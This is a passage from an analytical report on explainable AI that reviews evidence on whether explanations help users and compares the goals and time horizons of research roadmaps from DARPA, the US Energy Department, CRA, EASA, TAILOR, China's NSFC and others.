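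Even that estimate may be too high, because the effect was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk of bias but only 0.05, and not statistically significant, in those with a low risk. Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples. The review covers only classification tasks and counts only correct answers, so explanations could have other benefits that it did not measure, such as faster decisions or learning over months of use.

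A small average effect is compatible with the mushroom results. If some explanations expose errors and others make errors look plausible, their effects will largely cancel out. Developers therefore can't assume an explanation will help, and need to test their own system with the people who will use it.

### How often researchers test explanations on people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Only 253 had words in the title or abstract that suggested a test with people. The researchers read those papers and found that 128, or 0.7 per cent of the total, had run one.

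The 0.7 per cent is the share of papers in which the researchers confirmed a test, and the true share must be higher because their search was too narrow. The search matched only "human", "user" or "end-user" directly before a word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation" or "interview". It would find "user evaluation" but miss "user study", one of the most common names for such an experiment, and phrases like "an experiment with 501 participants". The researchers did not check a sample of the other 18,001 papers to see how many tests the search had missed.

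Suh and colleagues argue that even if their count were too low by a factor of ten, only 7 per cent of papers would have evaluated explanations with users. They also cite a review by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five did so. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Suh and colleagues' larger search also picked up papers that merely apply an existing method to a new problem. Even one in five is low for a field that claims to make AI understandable.

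Many of the tests were also weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not say how many people took part, and some tested only two or three experts. Others simply asked participants whether they found the system explainable, which does not measure prediction or decisions.

### Explanations for engineers

Some researchers would reply that many of these methods were never meant for the public. A saliency map can help an engineer discover that a wolf detector relies on snow, even if the same map would confuse a hiker. The Linz researchers note that machine-learning experts developed many explanation techniques for their own use. Haag's review deliberately excludes developers' diagnostic uses, so its small average doesn't cover them. Suh and colleagues accept that scientists who use explanations to make discoveries may not need a user study, because other experts can check the discovery.

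The reply is right about who should take part in the tests, but this makes faithfulness more important. A hiker can judge a mushroom from the pictures in an app without knowing how the network works, but an engineer needs to know what the network is doing and could waste weeks on a false account of it. Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether attribution scores reveal that a model responds to an irrelevant input, which is something an engineer would need to know, and two of the most popular methods performed close to chance. Persuasive displays can mislead experts too. Suh and colleagues cite research in which specialists greatly overestimated how well they understood explanation methods they had helped design.

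Engineers have an advantage over most users because they can check an explanation by changing the input and running the model again. A suitable measure for them would be the share of planted faults they find with the explanation method, compared with the share they find by ordinary testing in the same time.

Silva and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that a lack of standardised measurement was holding the field back. In 2026 *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* still found little research on which measures of reliance are valid across subjects, or on how to agree on them. No single score can suit every user, so researchers would do better to agree on a separate test for each job, such as picking mushrooms or finding faults in a network. Each test needs a fixed task, a comparison group without explanations, and enough wrong answers from the model to show whether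 people notice them.

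## What the roadmaps ask for at each horizon, and how the goals are set

The Energy Department's researchers aimed to find a rigorous way of judging explanations in about ten years. DARPA had scheduled evaluations of its explanation systems within four years. A goal's deadline depends on who wrote the plan and how long their funding lasts, as well as on how hard the work is.

### Goals by type and horizon

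The table groups the main goals from the earlier sections by type. Horizons run from each plan's publication, except for DARPA's 2016 programme, where they run from the start of work. The Energy Department's "long term" counts as ten years.

| Type | Under 5 years | 5 to 9 years | 10 years or more | No date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and methods | DARPA: explanation systems and a toolkit. Energy Department: software that links models, uncertainty methods. Anthropic: detection of most model problems | CRA: accurate interpretable models, uncertainty estimates for basic data shift | CRA: estimates for all data shift, effective explanations. Energy Department: automated testing | AI Forge: automated explanations, tracing of failures |
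| Benchmarks and measures | DARPA: common test problems. Energy Department: benchmarks and metrics | – | Energy Department: framework for judging explanations | AI Forge: benchmarks from real missions |
| Standards and definitions | Energy Department: documentation standards. EASA: first guidance | CRA: data provenance standards in two disciplines. Energy Department: definition of trustworthy AI | Energy Department: guidelines on when to require explanations | US national plans: standards for AI in general |
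| Training of researchers | – | – | – | CRA: centres with about 500 students each |
| Theory | DARPA: summary of psychological theories, computational model of explanation | CRA: theory of the sources of error | – | Mechanistic interpretability: how to divide a network into parts |
| Adoption | – | Energy Department: projects follow accepted standards. EASA: first approvals (forecast) | CRA: every system explains itself. Energy Department: most methods explainable or interpretable. EASA: single-pilot airliners (forecast) | – |
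| Legal requirement | – | EASA: final guidance | CRA: interpretable or explainable models in all high-risk uses | – |

Adoption goals come late in the roadmaps. No roadmap sets one for the first five years, and the goals that cover "most" or "every" system have horizons of ten to twenty years.

Theory, however, comes early. DARPA wanted its computational model of explanation within two years, and CRA wanted a good theory of error within five.

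Researchers expected to produce benchmark data for particular tasks quickly. In the overall plan from the Energy Department's workshop, E3SM lists open benchmark datasets among the results due in under two years. The same report makes a general framework for judging explanations a ten-year goal. The framework takes longer because a whole field has to agree on what makes an explanation good, while a small team can assemble a dataset.

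The pattern is based on only a few plans. DARPA's programme lasted four years, so all its goals had to go in the first column, regardless of difficulty. Only CRA, the Energy Department's researchers and EASA spread their goals over several columns. The row for training is nearly empty, which is odd because a doctoral student who starts when a plan is published needs about five years to finish.

Researchers may also find it unnatural to divide problems by date. In May 2022 the American and British science funders asked more than 40 AI researchers, most of them academics, to suggest priorities for joint work. One theme was what funding could achieve within two years, and another was the long term. Wing and Wooldridge report in *Findings and Recommendations of the May 2022 US-UK AI Workshop* that few participants "stuck to the script". Many problems needed both immediate funding and a long-term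 commitment, so the organisers arranged the findings by subject instead, and included explainable AI without a date.

### How the goals are chosen

Some evidence from medicine suggests that research priorities depend on who helps set them. Sally Crowe and colleagues (2015) compared the treatments that patients and clinicians jointly wanted tested with those in registered trials. Drugs, vaccines and similar products made up 18 per cent of the patients' and clinicians' priorities, 37 per cent of treatments in non-commercial trials and 86 per cent in commercial trials. Nobody has made the same comparison for explainable AI, but its plans come from four quite different processes.

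**Workshops and white papers.** CRA and the Energy Department collected goals from researchers. The Energy Department's workshop was a joint effort by two of its offices and experts from the research community (Berkeley Lab, 2022). With 156 white papers to draw on, the organisers could find problems a small committee would have missed. But this process is bad at ranking problems, because specialists have no reason to argue that their own subject matters less, and each of the 17 sessions led to a chapter. Participants agree most easily on things that help them all, such as shared data, benchmarks and research centres. They may also later apply for the funding they recommend.

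At DARPA, a programme manager designed the programme and could choose which problems to pursue and which to drop. DARPA's slides from November 2017 presented the need for explanation as six questions from a user, including "Why not something else?", "When do you fail?" and "How do I correct an error?" Gunning and Aha turned this need into three research problems: making models explainable, designing the display that presents explanations, and understanding the psychology of explanation. The manager paid a separate team to work on the psychology, which a workshop of computer scientists might have left out. This process favours goals that a team can demonstrate on schedule. It also depends heavily on the manager's assumptions, such as that there is a trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

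The aviation regulator EASA sets its goals by consultation. It writes drafts, tries them out with companies and invites comments. Manufacturers have the strongest reason to comment because they will have to comply. Passengers bear the risk, but few will read a technical proposal on machine learning. The process favours requirements that a company can document and an inspector can check, which may be why EASA's guidance covers the timing of explanations much more fully than their validity.

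DARPA says that the eight AI companies and the government agencies at the AI Forge workshop agreed on the challenges, and that the agenda also draws on conversations with the people who wrote the White House's Action Plan. DARPA then asked universities what they could contribute. Each university had to send a single response approved by a senior official, such as its vice president for research (*Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*), so a professor who thought a challenge was impossible had no direct way to tell DARPA.

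DARPA expects the programme to support "pre-competitive" research, which is work that rival companies are willing to share. That favours problems that all the companies have but none can sell a solution to. Consensus also gives each participant an informal veto. A company would have little reason to accept a challenge requiring it to publish its models' parameters. The agenda contains no such challenge, though there is no evidence that anyone proposed one. Universities will have members in the forum that runs AI Forge, so they may have more influence on later editions.

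People affected by an AI system's decisions, such as rejected loan applicants, had no formal role in any of these processes beyond the right to comment on EASA's drafts. None of the dated goals in the table would help someone challenge a decision, and in Europe the right to do so came from legislators and judges.

### A European roadmap with two horizons

TAILOR was an EU-funded network for research on trustworthy AI. CORDIS, the EU's research database, lists 54 partners in 20 countries and about 100 further laboratories. TAILOR's *Strategic Research and Innovation Roadmap* covers 2022 to 2030.

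The editors first sent a questionnaire to the leaders of the TAILOR network's research groups, but received too few answers to write a complete roadmap. They then collected ideas at workshops within each scientific group, and at three workshops with industry on the public sector, transport and healthcare. More than 80 people discussed the first draft in February 2022. That June, TAILOR's *Contribute to the Roadmap for Trustworthy AI 2020-2030* (2022) invited comments from the network's members.

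The workshops with industry produced some practical distinctions that computer scientists might have missed. Health specialists accepted black boxes for genomics research but wanted fully explainable systems for treating patients. Transport specialists suggested an explainable AI "rulebook" that would start by sorting the uses of AI into categories.

The recommendations have only two horizons, short term and long term, and neither has a date:

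| | Short term | Long term |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Methods for measuring how trustworthy a system is | Tools that audit systems continuously and correct them |
| Science | Ways of expressing knowledge that people and machines can both use, with metrics for explainability, safety and fairness | Agents that recognise when they need human supervision; a computational theory of mind |
| Use in practice | Benchmarks for systems that combine learning with explicit models; explanations for different kinds of user | Trustworthiness designed into systems from the start, especially risky ones |

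TAILOR's roadmap fits the expected pattern better than the American plans do, because it puts metrics and benchmarks first and the most ambitious theory last. But it treats measuring explanations as a short-term task, whereas the Energy Department's researchers, also writing in 2022 about much the same problem, thought a framework for judging explanations would take ten years. TAILOR may have used "short term" to mean urgent rather than quick. Its roadmap lists six qualities that a metric might cover, including faithfulness and stability, but sets no target for any of them.

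TAILOR's editors promised to set priorities and timing in a second version of the roadmap. A December 2024 notice, TAILOR's *Strategic Research and Innovation Roadmap 2022-2030*, still described the document as the first version. Without that timing, nobody can say whether TAILOR's short-term goals are late.

The network also hoped to influence lawmakers. Fredrik Heintz of Linköping University, TAILOR's coordinator, argues in AIhub's *The TAILOR roadmap for trustworthy AI* (2022) that legal specialists write many European proposals without enough knowledge of AI, and that researchers should provide that knowledge. A roadmap with dates would have been more useful to lawmakers, because they need to know whether a reliable test of explanations will exist when a law takes effect.

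### A Chinese plan with many numbers and no measure of explanation

The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) funds a research plan on "explainable and generalizable" AI. According to a translator's note in NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025), the Chinese term can mean either "explainable" or "interpretable", so the plan avoids a distinction that the American bodies disagree on.

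NSFC's major research plan asks why deep learning works, how to build explainable methods by combining learning with explicit rules, and how to use those methods in science. It sets no deadline for answering any of these questions. The list of projects changes each year, but the aims are essentially the same in the 2022 guide (*可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2022年度项目指南*) and the 2026 guide (*可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2026年度项目指南*).

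Many of the projects have precise targets. One project in the 2026 guide is a model that generates video of the physical world. It must run for at least 180 seconds and violate constraints such as conservation of energy in no more than 5 per cent of cases. Another is a model for diagnosing disease from tissue samples, with data from at least 100 centres and 500,000 patients.

Explainability never has a measurable target. A project in the 2022 guide asked for a method that needs less than one ten-thousandth of the usual number of training examples, handles at least three kinds of data, and is explainable, but it set no number for explainability. In 2025 NSFC asked for artificial neurons that are more explainable than existing designs, again without giving a way to compare them.

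The annual lists also cover explanation less than the plan's title suggests. The descriptions of 3 of 12 research directions mentioned it in 2022, 4 of 17 in 2025 and 1 of 11 in 2026. This count is rough, since other projects study why neural networks behave as they do during training. Such theory could eventually help people understand AI, but a doctor couldn't use it to learn why a model made a particular diagnosis.

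NSFC usefully differs from the American workshops in asking scientists to propose subjects for new plans. In *关于征集2026年度交叉科学部重大类型项目拟立项领域建议的通告* (2025), the division that manages the explainable AI plan invited proposals for plans worth 200 million yuan each (about $28 million) over eight years. For a related type of project, it barred members of its own advisory committee from making proposals. But the individual grants favour established researchers, because applicants to the explainable AI plan must hold a senior post, and postdoctoral researchers and students cannot apply.

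### Why horizons have become shorter

CRA's researchers looked ahead to 2040, the Energy Department's to about 2032 and TAILOR's to 2030. More recent plans cover much shorter periods. *Strategic Research, Innovation, and Deployment Agenda 2025-2027* (2024), which Heintz also helped to edit for Adra, a European association for AI, data and robotics, covers only three years. In August 2026 UKRI, the British government's research funder, announced £12 million for "speculative and high-risk" research on explainable AI in *Next generation artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026). UKRI wants a step change in explainability, but projects can last no more than 24 months. AI Forge projects last 12 months, and the American agencies review the programme's challenges every six months, according to NSF.

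The 20-year figure is the time allowed for reaching a goal and the six-month figure is the time between revisions, so one plan can have distant goals and frequent revisions. The bodies also differ in scope, because scientific societies plan for a whole field while funders plan for individual grants. DARPA's four-year programme began two years before CRA's 20-year roadmap appeared, so the shorter horizon came first.

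Comparing the same organization at different times is fairer, and these comparisons do point to shorter horizons in research. DARPA gave its explanation teams four years in 2017 and gives AI Forge teams one year. NSFC's larger grants lasted four years in the 2022 and 2025 guides and three in the 2026 guide, which also dropped the small exploratory projects. In 2025, Anthropic set a goal about two years ahead, and its interpretability team now concentrates on work that could produce useful results within 18 months.

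Funders usually explain short horizons by how fast AI is changing. TAILOR had to add a chapter on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, because these had become prominent since the network planned its work. Budget and planning cycles are another cause. Adra's three years match a planning period of the EU's research budget, and NSFC may be offering shorter grants because its current plan is nearing its end.

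In aviation, by contrast, the forecast date for autonomous airliners has slipped by at least 15 years. The work of showing that a new aircraft is safe has not sped up as AI research has.

### Whether long-range goals still make sense

The case against long-range goals is that researchers have predicted AI badly, including at CRA's workshops. A funder that had followed CRA's roadmap closely would have spent years supporting research on explaining specialised models while general-purpose chatbots spread. AI systems now also do a growing share of AI research, which makes it harder to estimate how long a problem will take to solve. Nobody is accountable for a 20-year goal either, since most of the people who set it will have changed jobs before it falls due.

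But some of the necessary work is slow. EASA allowed six years between its first roadmap and final guidance for the simpler systems. A study of whether doctors become too reliant on explanations over two years has to run for two years. Because companies already pay for work with a quick return, Wing and Wooldridge asked their participants which problems lie beyond industry's time horizon. A university can't keep a team together for such problems if each grant lasts 12 months and the next agenda may omit the subject.

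A plan that is revised often can soon lose most of its original goals. If each new edition of the AI Forge agenda kept four out of five challenges, only about one in nine of the original challenges would remain after ten editions, or five years. The first revision already merged or dropped several.

The aims of explanation research have changed much less than its methods. DARPA's question "When do you fail?" dates from 2017, before today's AI agents existed, and in October 2026 GovSignals listed "Predict Emerging Failure" as the first AI Forge challenge. Between those dates, researchers moved from saliency maps to sparse autoencoders and then to translating a model's activity into text. Predicting failures would have been a better ten-year goal than perfecting any of these methods, because it would still be useful.

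The best-known technology roadmap, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, shows how a long horizon can work in a fast-moving field. Chip companies published it from the late 1990s to 2016, looking about 15 years ahead and revising it regularly. They coloured each target according to whether manufacturers had a solution, knew of one, or knew of none, so readers could see where progress depended on a discovery. Chip makers had a great advantage because they could measure transistor size and everyone agreed that smaller was better.

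Explanation has no single measure of that kind, but funders could still use the same colours. Linear probes for known types of harmful request would count as an existing solution, and uncertainty ranges for the climate of 2060 as a problem with no known solution. Funders could also define distant goals by what people should be able to do. For example, by 2036 the staff of a flood-warning centre should be able to identify in advance four-fifths of the forecasts that their AI system will get badly wrong, with no more than one false alarm for each error they catch. Researchers could then tell whether they were getting closer to the goal even if they changed their methods every six months.
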